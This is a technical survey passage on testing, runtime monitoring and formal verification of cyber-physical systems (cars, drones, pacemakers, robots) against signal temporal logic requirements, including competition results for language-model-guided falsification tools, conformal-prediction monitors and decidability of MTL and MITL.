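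In 2026, no tool found a violation of two of the requirements it tried. The first is for a steam condenser whose input may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and it says that the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The second is for the synthetic model SB2, and it says that whenever the output is 90 or lower, it must fall below 50 within six seconds. The condenser requirement had been violated the year before. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, found a violation in all ten trials, using 45 simulations on average, when it could choose the shape of the input itself. No tool found a violation for SB2 in either year, so it remains unknown from the competition results whether one exists.

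### The pacemaker benchmark

The pacemaker model has one input, the lower rate limit. This is the heart rate that the device should maintain, and it can vary between 50 and 90 beats per minute. The simulation lasts ten seconds, and the requirement is

G_[0,10] (paceCount ≤ 15) ∧ F_[0,10] (paceCount ≥ 8)

The two bounds closely match the input range. Ten seconds contain 15 beats at 90 beats per minute and 8.3 at 50. ATheNA's hand-written score for this benchmark is better when the rate limit stays low throughout, which suggests that violations are most likely to come from a count that stays below 8. As with AT1, the search has to move every control point towards the same extreme.

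Because the pulse count is a whole number, the robustness has flat regions, as it does with gears. This may be why ForeSee, which improves its inputs by small steps, found no violations in ten trials. ATheNA uses an additional score that changes smoothly with the rate limit. It found a violation in every trial, after 130 simulations on average, compared with 4.8 for GLLMPro.

A violation here shows that the model and the formula disagree, and it need not mean danger to a patient. A pacemaker stimulates the heart only when natural activity is absent, so in a patient whose own heart is beating well, fewer than eight pulses in ten seconds would be correct. The formula makes no allowance for natural beats. (Insulin controllers, another target of such searches, come up in the section on medical devices.)

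### Language models that propose inputs

GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 on its first simulation in all ten trials. Its prompt to GPT-5 contains the requirement, the names of the signals and the robustness of earlier inputs. Signal names such as "throttle", "brake" and "speed" give the model useful information before any simulation has run.

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, works similarly but requests one input at a time. Its prompt lists the ten most recent inputs with their robustness and some of the resulting output values. It also includes the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. For the near miss on AT1, this is second 20, when the speed was 119.6. In nested formulas, the critical time comes from the innermost operator. For G_[0,10] F_[1,3] (x ≥ 0), the "eventually" might have its lowest robustness at second 2, because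 the highest value of x between seconds 3 and 5 is unusually low. If x takes this value at second 3, then second 3 is the critical time, and lowering x there lowers the robustness of the whole formula.

With GPT-5 mini as its language model, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, counting two ties, against the tools of the 2025 competition. The ranking was by number of successful trials, then by mean number of simulations. For six requirements, every run found a violation in its first simulation. To save money, the team capped each run at 100 simulations instead of 1,500, so the success rates may be underestimates.

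LLM-Falsifier found no violations of the gear requirements AT51 and AT54, the steam condenser requirement, or a version of the magnet requirement that allows a larger error and is therefore harder to violate. On the ordinary magnet requirement it succeeded in one run out of ten, whereas random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures on the gear requirements to flat robustness, which results from gears being whole numbers. FReaK was more dependable, finding violations of all 21 requirements in every trial in 2025, though it usually needs more simulations than LLM-Falsifier.

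To find out which information helps, the team removed parts of the prompt. They used the smaller GPT-5 nano for this test. Each cell again shows the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations.

| Prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC3 | CC4 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (14.7) | 0 | 10 (12.0) |
| With formula and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (1.0) | 3 (32.0) | 5 (59.0) |
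| With output values too | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (1.0) | 3 (50.0) | 4 (49.5) |
| With critical time too | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 | 7 (29.0) |

For AT1 and CC3, almost all of the improvement comes from the formula and the names. AT6b is less obvious because the car has to gain speed while the engine stays slow, and the output values and critical times help much more. On CC5, the extra information made the results worse. Its formula contains four temporal operators, which a small model may have misread. GPT-5 mini, with more time to reason, succeeded on CC5 in all ten runs.

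Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rightly argue that a purely numerical method could hardly succeed on its first simulation, since it has no information at that point, but the advantage over such a method can be small. Four simulations are enough to combine constant full or zero throttle with constant full or zero braking, and one of them violates AT1. NNx is a further magnet requirement and another of the six immediate successes. GPT-5 nano succeeded on it at once in every run even with the formula and all names removed, so it cannot have needed to understand the signals. The comparison with random sampling is also incomplete. The results table shows zero random successes for NNx and the F-16, but according to the 2025 competition report, nobody tested random sampling on them in that input format.

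A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On AT1, LLM-Falsifier needed one simulation and FReaK needed 4.8, but GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission model. Running about four fewer simulations would save a lot of time on a model that runs for hours, but very little on one that finishes in seconds.

### When the search finds nothing

Several tools each failed in ten trials to find a violation in the steam condenser, which would look safe if FReaK had not found one in 2025. FlexiFal, the tool presented in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025), handles such failures correctly. If it runs out of time without finding a valid counterexample, it reports failure and draws no conclusion about the system.

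A search can fail because the input description excludes the violation. If the brake is set only at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, no candidate for AT1 can contain a brief tap on the brake, however many simulations the search runs. The competition results for AT51, which requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, show this effect. With the prescribed input format, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average. In the category where participants could choose the shape of the inputs, it succeeded in only one trial, after 923 simulations.

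In its ten trials on AT1, random sampling ran 15,000 simulations without finding a violation. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 5,000 inputs violate AT1. This bound is probably true but nearly useless as a safety argument, because anyone who holds the accelerator down for 20 seconds will produce the violation. The bound assumes that all pedal movements are equally likely, but drivers press the pedal to the floor far more often than happens in random sampling.

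Directed searches do not allow even this calculation, because they choose each input based on earlier results and so their simulations are not an independent sample. When a search finds no violation, it supports no conclusion, and Pedrielli and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Their algorithm, Part-X, estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement. It divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness in each. Part-X classifies a box as satisfying the requirement if even the pessimistic prediction for it is above zero, and as violating the requirement if even the optimistic prediction is below zero. It splits the remaining boxes and takes more samples until the budget runs out or the boxes become too small to split. It also continues to sample the classified boxes and can reclassify them.

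In the competition, Part-X was allowed 2,000 simulations per trial and reported 95% confidence bounds on the share of prescribed inputs that violate each requirement. For AT1, it found violations in all ten trials, and the upper bound was 0.06%, which is consistent with the failure of random sampling. For AT53, the third-gear requirement, the bounds were 84% and 100%.

Other bounds are clearly wrong. Both were zero for AT52, the second-gear requirement, but Part-X itself found violations in all ten trials. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average, which implies that roughly 1.3% of inputs violate the requirement. Both bounds were also zero for CC4, which CRLFal and ForeSee each violated in eight of ten trials. They were zero again for the F-16, even though its input consists of only three starting angles. The Bayesian optimiser in the same toolbox made the simulated aircraft hit the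 ground in every trial, after 123 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth. The statistical guarantee depends on how well the Gaussian processes describe the robustness, and for these requirements the fit was evidently poor. An upper bound of zero from Part-X is therefore no basis for declaring a system safe.

Even a perfect search would cover only the simulated system. Moradi and colleagues explicitly assume that the simulation and the faults they inject accurately represent the real system. If a braking model leaves out worn tyres, no search will find the collisions they cause. A counterexample can also be an artefact of the model, but engineers can check this by repeating that input on the real machine.

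## Monitoring a system while it runs

A monitor in a moving car can use only the samples it has received so far, whereas a program that checks recorded traffic can read the whole trace before giving a verdict. The monitor must also finish processing each sample before the next one arrives, which gives it ten milliseconds per sample at 100 samples a second.

### One sample at a time

A monitor evaluates its formula from the predicates outwards, as in the earlier hand calculations, and updates the result with each new sample. The operators "always" and "eventually" take the most computation because they need a minimum or maximum over a time window. A three-second window at 100 samples a second contains about 300 values.

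Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, use an algorithm by Lemire that avoids rechecking every reading in the window when a new one arrives. Suppose the monitor needs the maximum of the last three decelerations, and the readings are 5, 2, 3 and 1. The monitor keeps a list of candidates for the maximum, with the largest first. When the 3 arrives, it deletes the 2, because the 3 is larger and will stay in the window longer. This leaves 5, 3. When the 1 arrives, the 5 is too old and drops out, so the list is 3, 1 and the maximum is 3. Each reading enters the list once and leaves at most once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window. The memory can grow, because when a signal falls steadily, no reading is deleted before it expires and the list holds the entire window.

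Some rules without a time limit need very little memory to check. For "the gap is always at least 10 metres", the monitor stores only the smallest margin so far. The braking rule without a deadline, G (d < 10 → F b ≥ 4), where d is the gap and b the deceleration, also needs only one stored number, T. After each sample, the new T is the larger of b − 4 and the smaller of d − 10 and the old T. T falls below zero when the gap becomes too short and rises again when the car brakes hard. A negative T therefore means only that the car has yet to brake hard enough, which it may still do.

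### A verdict about the next five seconds

If a car must brake within the next five seconds and has not yet done so, nobody can say whether it will comply. The simplest solution is to wait until the horizon has passed before giving a verdict. Rewriting the formula with past operators, as described earlier, also delays the verdict until then.

Waiting for the full horizon can delay a verdict that is already certain. Take a surgical tool that must come to rest within two seconds of an alarm and then stay at rest for three:

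G (↑alarm → F_[0,2] G_[0,3] still)

Any three-second rest that starts within 2 seconds of the alarm includes the period from 2 to 3 seconds after the alarm. If the tool moves at 2.5 seconds, the robot has already broken the rule, but the rewritten formula does not become false until 5 seconds.

A monitor with three verdicts avoids this delay. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* uses the verdict "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. Such a monitor reports the moving tool at 2.5 seconds. However, "unknown" covers both a car that is already braking almost hard enough and one that has not reacted at all.

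Deshmukh and colleagues replace the three verdicts with a lower and an upper bound on the final robustness. For samples that have not arrived, the monitor assumes the lowest and highest values the predicate can take. It then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to the lower and upper values separately. The trace is certain to violate the formula if the upper bound is negative, and certain to satisfy it if the lower bound is positive.

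The braking manoeuvre from the section on formulas shows how the bounds change. The rule is G_[0,2] (d < 10 → F_[0,1] b ≥ 4), or the same rule with a half-second deadline. We assume the gap d always lies between 0 and 100 metres and the deceleration b between 0 and 9 m/s².

| Latest sample (s) | d (m) | b (m/s²) | Bounds, 1 s deadline | Bounds, 0.5 s deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | −4 to 5 | −4 to 5 |
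| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | −4 to 5 | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 3 | −4 to 2 | −4 to −1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 to 1 | −1 to −1 |

The lower bound stays at −4 as long as the gap could still close later without any braking. With the half-second deadline, the upper bound turns negative at 1.5 seconds, because the deadline for the short gap at 1 second has passed and later braking can't make up for it. With the one-second deadline, both bounds reach 1 when the sample for 2 seconds arrives, one second before the formula's horizon. Later samples could only raise the margins at 1.5 and 2 seconds, and the smallest margin is already fixed at 1.

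Early verdicts can also save time in simulation. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a diesel engine model that takes five seconds to simulate one second of operation. In 1,000 runs with a limit on overshoot, the monitor could stop 801 early, which cut the total time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. With a version of the limit that allowed no run to stop early, monitoring added less than 0.2% to the time. But monitoring can take longer than the simulation time it saves. In a tool that grades students' robot programs, one test needed about 25 minutes of monitoring, while stopping early saved only six minutes of simulation.

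*Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) uses a falling upper bound as a warning. Its simulated surveillance drone must stay at least half a metre from every obstacle throughout a 120-second flight. For an "always" rule like this, the upper bound is essentially the smallest margin so far, so it falls as the drone approaches an obstacle but does not rise when the drone moves away. To report recovery as well, a monitor has to evaluate the rule again, starting from later moments.

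### Predicting with a model of the machine

The bounds above allow for impossible futures, such as a car that stops instantly from 100 km/h. A monitor with a model of the machine can exclude them. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* calculates in advance, for each stage of a task, the set of states from which some control input can still complete the task. While the machine runs, the monitor tracks the stage and checks whether the current state is in that stage's set. If it isn't, a violation is unavoidable and the monitor raises an alarm.

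The paper proves that such a monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations if the model is exact. The model has no random disturbances, so the proof does not cover a gust of wind or a patch of ice. Unlike earlier monitors of this kind, this one can handle nested operators such as F_[0,2] G_[0,3], but it does not accept every nested formula. Its grammar allows "and" between temporal formulas but not "or", which excludes "if the gap is short, then eventually brake" because that is equivalent to "the gap is not short, or eventually brake".

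The alarm also comes too late to prevent a violation. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is ahead, the monitor still classifies the situation as feasible at 26 metres, because some input would avoid a collision, although the controller might not choose it. The monitor raises the alarm at 24 metres, when the collision is already inevitable.

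### Predicting from earlier runs

Another way is to learn from past runs what the controller will probably do. A neural network can predict the next few seconds of a trace, and the monitor can compute the robustness of the prediction. The difficulty is to know how far to trust it. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the errors of past predictions into a safety margin:

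1. Train the predictor on one set of runs and set aside k others for calibration.
2. For each calibration run, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort the k results and take number ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call it C. The brackets mean rounding up, and δ is the acceptable probability of error.
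4. During operation, give the all-clear only if the predicted robustness is greater than C.

The actual robustness is then at least the predicted robustness minus C, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This holds however bad the predictor is, but a worse predictor leads to a larger C and fewer all-clears. The method needs at least 19 calibration runs for δ = 5% and at least 999 for δ = 0.1%. With fewer runs, the result needed in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so C is infinite.

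The rule for a simulated F-16 was that its altitude must not drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the margin covered the prediction error in 96 of 100 test flights, and the monitor never gave a false all-clear. The team also tested two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 calibration runs each. For each controller, the margin covered the error in 95 of 100 drives. With one of them, the monitor once gave the all-clear for a car that then left its permitted part of the lane.

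A second version of the method puts a margin around every predicted state and computes the worst robustness within these margins. Engineers can then see which predicate might be violated and when. In the F-16 test, this version required dividing the 5% error among 200 time steps, which raised the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 3,999. The team had too little data to try this version in CARLA.

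### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee holds on average over all runs, including the calibration runs. If 5% of drives take place in heavy rain, a monitor could be wrong on every one of them and still meet its 95% target.

The proof by Lindemann and colleagues limits overly optimistic predictions to 5% of all runs. It does not show that 95% of all-clears are correct, although they word their theorem that way. If the monitor gives the all-clear in one run out of ten, up to half of the all-clears could be wrong. The guarantee also applies only to a single check at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that makes ten checks per drive could give at least one wrong all-clear in up to half of the drives.

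All this assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) tested a case where it does not. They added random noise to a recorded F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for the test, and the basic method missed its target of 80%.

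They choose a larger C, which requires an upper limit ε on how much conditions change. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. For the noisy flights it was about 0.14, so to meet the 80% target the method took C from about the 94% point of the sorted list. If ε is as large as δ, no finite C is enough.

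That limit is tight. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to move a box past a human inspector. Shifting the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each horizontal direction gave an estimated ε of 0.051. The team was aiming for 80% confidence, but at 95% this shift would have been too large. They also needed hundreds of runs under the new conditions to estimate ε, which a manufacturer does not have before deployment.

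Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration runs that resemble a small sample from deployment. They use this weighting to learn formulas from data, but it could also help a monitor. Prediction is also difficult when a system could do one of several distinct things. A car at a junction may turn left or right, and a single predicted path between the two fits neither. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) is about such cases.

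### RTAMT on a robot

RTAMT, the monitoring library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, works with the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs exchange messages on named channels. The user writes a text file that gives the formula and the channel for each signal. RTAMT reads the channels at a fixed rate and publishes the robustness on its own channel, where any other program can use it.

The slowest configuration, written in Python and using continuous time, took about 0.5 milliseconds per sample on a ten-core desktop computer. That is 5% of the time between samples at 100 samples a second, and 50% at 1,000. A C++ version was roughly ten times faster for online monitoring, especially with long windows. A robot's on-board computer may well be slower than the test machine.

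Yamaguchi and colleagues tried RTAMT on a simulated household robot from Toyota. One formula required the robot to stay more than 0.3 metres from all obstacles, and three others covered perception, path planning and motion control. When the team deliberately made the planner produce wrong waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The planning formula failed before the distance formula did, while the perception and control formulas stayed true, which pointed to the planner as the faulty component.

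The result is encouraging, but the perception formula compares the robot's detections with the true positions of objects, which are available only in a simulator. The formulas for perception and control also tolerate an error for up to five seconds. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot can travel 1.1 metres in that time, far more than the 0.3-metre margin.

### Wrong verdicts from bad data

A monitor can evaluate its formula correctly and still be wrong about whether the machine is following the rule. The machine can break the rule between two samples unless the margin is large enough for the sampling rate (see the section on robustness). For a drone flying at 10 m/s with ten distance readings a second, a margin of half a metre is enough, so a monitor for the half-metre rule needs a threshold of one metre.

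Missing messages are more dangerous. RTAMT's published ROS code stores the latest message from each channel, and the monitor reads the stored value at each evaluation. If the distance sensor fails while the gap is 12 metres, the monitor keeps using 12 metres and reports no violation. A second formula that limits the age of every message would detect the failure.

*Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that calculates when it next needs a reading. In the paper's example, a factory robot is too far from the nearest conveyor to reach it within two minutes, so the monitor can ignore the robot's sensors for that long. The method is meant to save energy, but the same calculation shows how long an unplanned gap in the data can safely last.

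When time stamps come from different computers, differences between their clocks can hide a missed deadline. Yamaguchi and colleagues assume a perfect clock in continuous time. An uncorrected clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million gains 0.18 seconds in an hour. A car that brakes 0.6 seconds after the gap closes may then appear to have reacted in 0.42 seconds, within a half-second deadline. If the clocks never differ by more than 0.05 seconds, setting the deadline in the formula to 0.45 seconds catches every late reaction but also causes some false alarms.

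Sensor noise can cause false alarms for "always" requirements and hide violations of "eventually" requirements. Suppose a car must always keep a gap of at least 10 metres, the true gap is 10.3 metres, and the sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Only about one reading in 740 falls below 10 metres, but at 100 readings a second this causes a false alarm about every seven seconds. If the requirement is instead "the car brakes hard within one second", a single spike in the measured deceleration is enough to satisfy it, even if the car never brakes hard.

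Monitors usually reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row. At 100 readings a second, G F_[0,0.02] (gap ≥ 10) is false only if three consecutive readings are below 10. If the errors are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every 47 days. It delays a genuine alarm by only 0.02 seconds. Waiting does not help when a sensor always reads half a metre too high.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

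An alarm is useful only if something can still be done about the problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a design called runtime assurance, in which a complex, unverified controller runs the machine during normal operation. A monitor checks the controller and, when something goes wrong, activates a simpler fallback that brings the machine to a safe state, possibly with reduced performance. In a car, the fallback might only brake in its lane.

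The monitor in this design must not wait for the requirement itself to fail. It has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. For the car at 20 m/s, full braking takes 25 metres. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 8 metres first. With one metre for sensor error, the monitor has to hand over at 34 metres. For a speed v in metres per second and a stationary obstacle, the rule is

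G (free road > v²/16 + 0.4v + 1)

The monitor switches to the fallback as soon as this formula becomes false. The car then has room to stop, provided the road is dry enough for braking at 8 m/s² and the car does not accelerate before the brakes respond.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) bases the switch on predictions. Its monitor computes the lowest robustness among all trajectories within the conformal margin and triggers a safety override if that value is negative. Because a single trajectory with negative robustness is enough, the monitor intervenes earlier than the model-based monitor above, but also more often in situations that would have turned out well.

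Unnecessary interventions can be dangerous. Full braking on a motorway endangers the car behind, and stopping a surgical robot or an insulin pump is not always safe either. The design also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If that controller takes over again as soon as the formula is true, the two controllers may alternate several times a second. Requiring the formula to have been true for the past two seconds, H_[0,2] safe, prevents this.

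Desai and colleagues also use the monitor to check whether a verification result still applies. They checked their drone's high-level software by model checking, which found that the drone could take off with a low battery. Simulation had missed this because every simulated flight started with a full battery. But the model-checking results hold only if the drone always stays within a certain distance of its planned straight line and reaches the next waypoint in time. The team estimated both limits from more than 1,000 trajectories. When the drone then flew a figure of eight 50 times, it broke the limits twice, so the monitor needs to check them in flight. An alarm means that the model-checking results no longer apply, even if the drone is still well away from any obstacle.

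## Proving that every behaviour complies

A proof covers every behaviour of a model, so it can expose faults that testing easily misses. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes such a fault. A self-driving car has a planner that draws its path, a safety system that brakes hard if the car strays from the path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. Each part works on its own. But in a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the car stray, and the safety system brakes. The steering limit is stricter at the lower speed, so the car can get stuck in the middle of a junction, moving forward in jerks. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths.

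To prove that this cannot happen, engineers need a model of all three components and of the car's motion. If the model left out the steering limit, the proof could succeed even though the real car would still get stuck. The model must also bound whatever the engineers do not control, such as the grip of the road or the acceleration of other cars.

### Why exact times are a problem

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case. In MTL the trouble comes from single-point windows, as in

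G (p → F_[5,5] q)

which requires a q exactly five time units after every p.

In continuous time, one time unit can contain any number of events, so the pattern of events within it can represent a computer's whole memory at one step of a calculation. With the window [1,1], a formula can require every event to recur exactly one unit later, except where the computer changes its memory. A behaviour that satisfies the formula is a complete record of the calculation, with one step per time unit. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a behaviour exists could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do. Checking whether a model complies with a formula is also impossible in general, because a model that allows every behaviour complies exactly when no behaviour satisfies the formula's negation.

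The copying can introduce errors on logs of time-stamped events. The formula can still ensure that each p is followed by a q one unit later. But an extra q may appear where the log has no entry one unit earlier, and a formula with only future operators cannot exclude it. Such formulas describe a computer whose memory can acquire spurious entries. Ouaknine and Worrell showed in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* that this makes the problem decidable for finite logs. They first announced the result in 2005, contradicting several published claims. The algorithm is of little practical use, because its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. With past operators, a formula can also require a p one unit before each q, which makes the problem undecidable again.

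### Metric interval temporal logic

MITL, the version of MTL without single-point time windows, is decidable even in continuous time. In *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996), Alur, Feder and Henzinger allow a formula to require that q occur between 4.9 and 5.1 time units after p, but not that it occur exactly 5 time units after p.

Suppose p occurs a thousand times within a second. With an exact window, a checker has to store a thousand moments. With a wider window, one q can satisfy the requirement for many of the p's, so a limited number of stopwatches is enough. That number grows with the largest constant in the formula once the constants are converted to whole numbers. The limits 4.9 and 5.1 become 49 and 51 tenths, while 4.999 and 5.001 become 4,999 and 5,001 thousandths, so very narrow windows require much more computation.

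| Logic | Behaviours | Is there an algorithm for every formula? |
|---|---|---|
| MTL | continuous time, infinite | no |
| MTL | time-stamped events, infinite | no, but models can be checked against a fragment that includes invariants and bounded responses |
| MTL without past operators | time-stamped events, finite | yes, at an impractical cost |
| MTL with past operators | time-stamped events | no |
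| MTL | discrete time | yes, with exponential memory |
| MITL | continuous time, infinite, finitely many changes in any finite period | yes, with exponential memory |
| MITL in which every window starts at 0 or never ends | as for MITL | yes, with polynomial memory |

The last row matters most in practice because it covers the patterns for bounded response, minimum dwell time and settling. Discrete time also makes MTL decidable, but it makes timing less precise. If a digital clock counts exactly five ticks between two events, the real interval may be anywhere between just over four time units and just under six.

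Even some exact requirements fit into MITL. "The first lock after an alarm comes exactly five seconds later" becomes

G (alarm → (G_(0,5) ¬lock ∧ F_(0,5] lock))

where a round bracket excludes the end point. The arm must not lock before five seconds have passed, but it must lock by then. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, in *The cost of punctuality*, later identified a part of MTL that allows some single-point windows and is no harder to check than MITL.

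### Model checking with timed automata

A timed automaton consists of a finite number of locations and some clocks, which all run at the same rate. Moving to another location can reset clocks, and conditions on the clocks determine when the automaton may move. Alur and colleagues check such a model against an MITL formula in three steps:

1. Negate the formula and translate the result into a timed automaton that accepts exactly the violations.
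2. Combine this automaton with the model, so that both follow the same behaviour.
3. Search the combination for an infinite run. If there is none, the model complies. Otherwise the run is a counterexample.

The formula has to be negated before it is translated into a timed automaton, because for some timed automata, no other timed automaton accepts exactly the behaviours they reject.

Suppose a car's sensor needs 0.05 to 0.15 seconds to report a short gap, its computer 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to decide, and its brakes 0.06 to 0.16 seconds to engage. Braking must start within 0.5 seconds of the gap becoming too short. The automaton for the negated formula starts a clock at that moment and accepts if the clock passes 0.5 before the car brakes. The search finds a violation, because the longest delays add up to 0.51 seconds. If the three delays are independent and uniformly distributed, only about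 one run in 6,000 violates the requirement, and 1,000 random simulations would miss the violation about 85% of the time.

The search can cover all clock readings, although there are infinitely many. Two sets of readings allow the same future moves if they have the same whole seconds, the same clocks showing a whole number, and the same order of fractions. Readings of 1.3 and 0.6 are equivalent to 1.4 and 0.9, since the whole seconds match and the second clock will be the first to reach its next whole second in both cases. Once a clock passes the largest constant in the model, its exact reading no longer matters. This leaves finitely many classes, but their number grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

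Clocks suit delays in software and communication but cannot represent a gap that shrinks at a varying speed. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) goes back to counting steps. It samples signals at fixed ticks and translates the STL formula into LTL for SPIN, an established model checker. Its main case is a 33-node model of the human heart. One requirement is that the ventricles activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the atria, which at 1,000 ticks per second means 180 to 240 ticks later.

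Roop and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree if signals stay constant between ticks. This assumption holds for a digital controller's output but not for a car's motion. They also argue that sampling at twice the signal's highest frequency is enough, which is wrong for threshold predicates. If a sine wave of amplitude 1 is sampled four times per period, the samples can all be about 0.71 or −0.71. The predicate "s > 0.9" is then false at every tick, although the wave exceeds 0.9 in every period.

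### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis works with the differential equations directly. It computes, one time step after another, a set that contains every state the model can be in. Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, use a one-variable example that could describe a small robot. It starts within half a metre of a mark and moves forward at 0.9 to 1.1 metres per second. It must pass the 1-metre line within five seconds:

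F_[0,5] (x > 1)

After t seconds, its position x is between −0.5 + 0.9t and 0.5 + 1.1t. After one second the range is 0.4 to 1.6 metres, so only some runs have crossed the line. After 1.8 seconds the range is 1.12 to 2.48 metres, so every run has crossed, and the computation can stop without covering the remaining 3.2 seconds.

Lercher and Althoff distinguish two kinds of open verdict. "Unknown" means that the set contains both states that satisfy the predicate and states that do not, so the tool needs to compute the set more accurately. "Inconclusive" means that the tool has not yet computed the set for the time in question, so it needs to compute more time steps.

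Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. Suppose a tool calculates that the robot will be between 3.6 and 6.4 metres after five seconds, while the exact range is 4 to 6. The table shows how this affects checking the requirement G_[0,5] (x ≤ c), which limits how far the robot may travel.

| Limit c (m) | Do all runs comply? | Computed set | What the set proves |
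|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | yes | entirely below the limit | compliance |
| 6.2 | yes | extends past the limit | nothing |
| 5.8 | no | extends past the limit | nothing |
| 3 | no | entirely above the limit at 5 s | violation by every run |

The computed set overlaps the forbidden zone whether the limit is 6.2 or 5.8 metres, but the robot can actually enter the zone only when the limit is 5.8. For 6.2, a more accurate set would show that the robot stays out. For 5.8, the tool has to produce an actual run that enters the zone, such as one that starts at 0.5 metres, moves at 1.1 metres per second and reaches 6 metres.

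A tool that checks each predicate separately against the set of reachable positions can fail to prove a requirement that every run meets, even when the sets are exact. Suppose the robot must be short of 1 metre after one second or beyond 1.5 metres after two. Every run complies, because a robot that has reached 1 metre after one second is at 1.9 metres or more a second later. But the exact ranges are 0.4 to 1.6 metres after one second and 1.3 to 2.7 after two, so neither predicate holds across its whole range. The tool marks both predicates "unknown", and therefore the requirement too, because the sets don't record which position after one second leads to which position after two.

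### From two variables to a thousand

Kochdumper and Bak (2023) solve this problem for linear systems in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their program tracks which starting states and inputs lead to which reachable states. It begins with a single time step for the whole period and removes all combinations of starting state and input that certainly satisfy the formula. If none remain, the system complies. If some remain, the program searches for one that certainly violates the formula and returns it as a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the time step and tries again. The program always ends with the right answer unless the system lies exactly on the border between compliance and violation, in which case it runs forever.

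In one test, a mobile robot had to visit one zone within four seconds and a second zone exactly six seconds after that, while avoiding a third. An earlier method by Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, which checks predicates against whole sets, cannot confirm this because the entire reachable set is never inside the first zone at once. Kochdumper and Bak's program proved it in 2.89 seconds. The formula contains a single-point window, so the result shows that a tool can settle a particular case even when the general problem is undecidable.

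They also tested the program on six benchmarks from a 2022 competition for reachability tools, with between 48 and 1,000 state variables. Each benchmark came with one requirement that the system just met and one that it just missed. For the largest, a variable had to stay above 0.07 from time 3 to 4 or else fall below it between times 4 and 6. The program proved this in 53 seconds, and when the 6 was changed to a 5, it found a counterexample in 51 seconds. Each of the twelve checks took less than a minute. The formulas extended at most 14 time units ahead, and in two of the benchmarks only 0.004.

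*STLmc* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2022) instead translates the question into a logical formula about real numbers and passes it to a general-purpose solver, which settles it up to a chosen robustness threshold. The tool accepts many kinds of hybrid system, including systems that switch between modes. On one small linear example it took 1,462 seconds, compared with 0.25 for Kochdumper and Bak's program, and it did not finish any of the larger examples within an hour.

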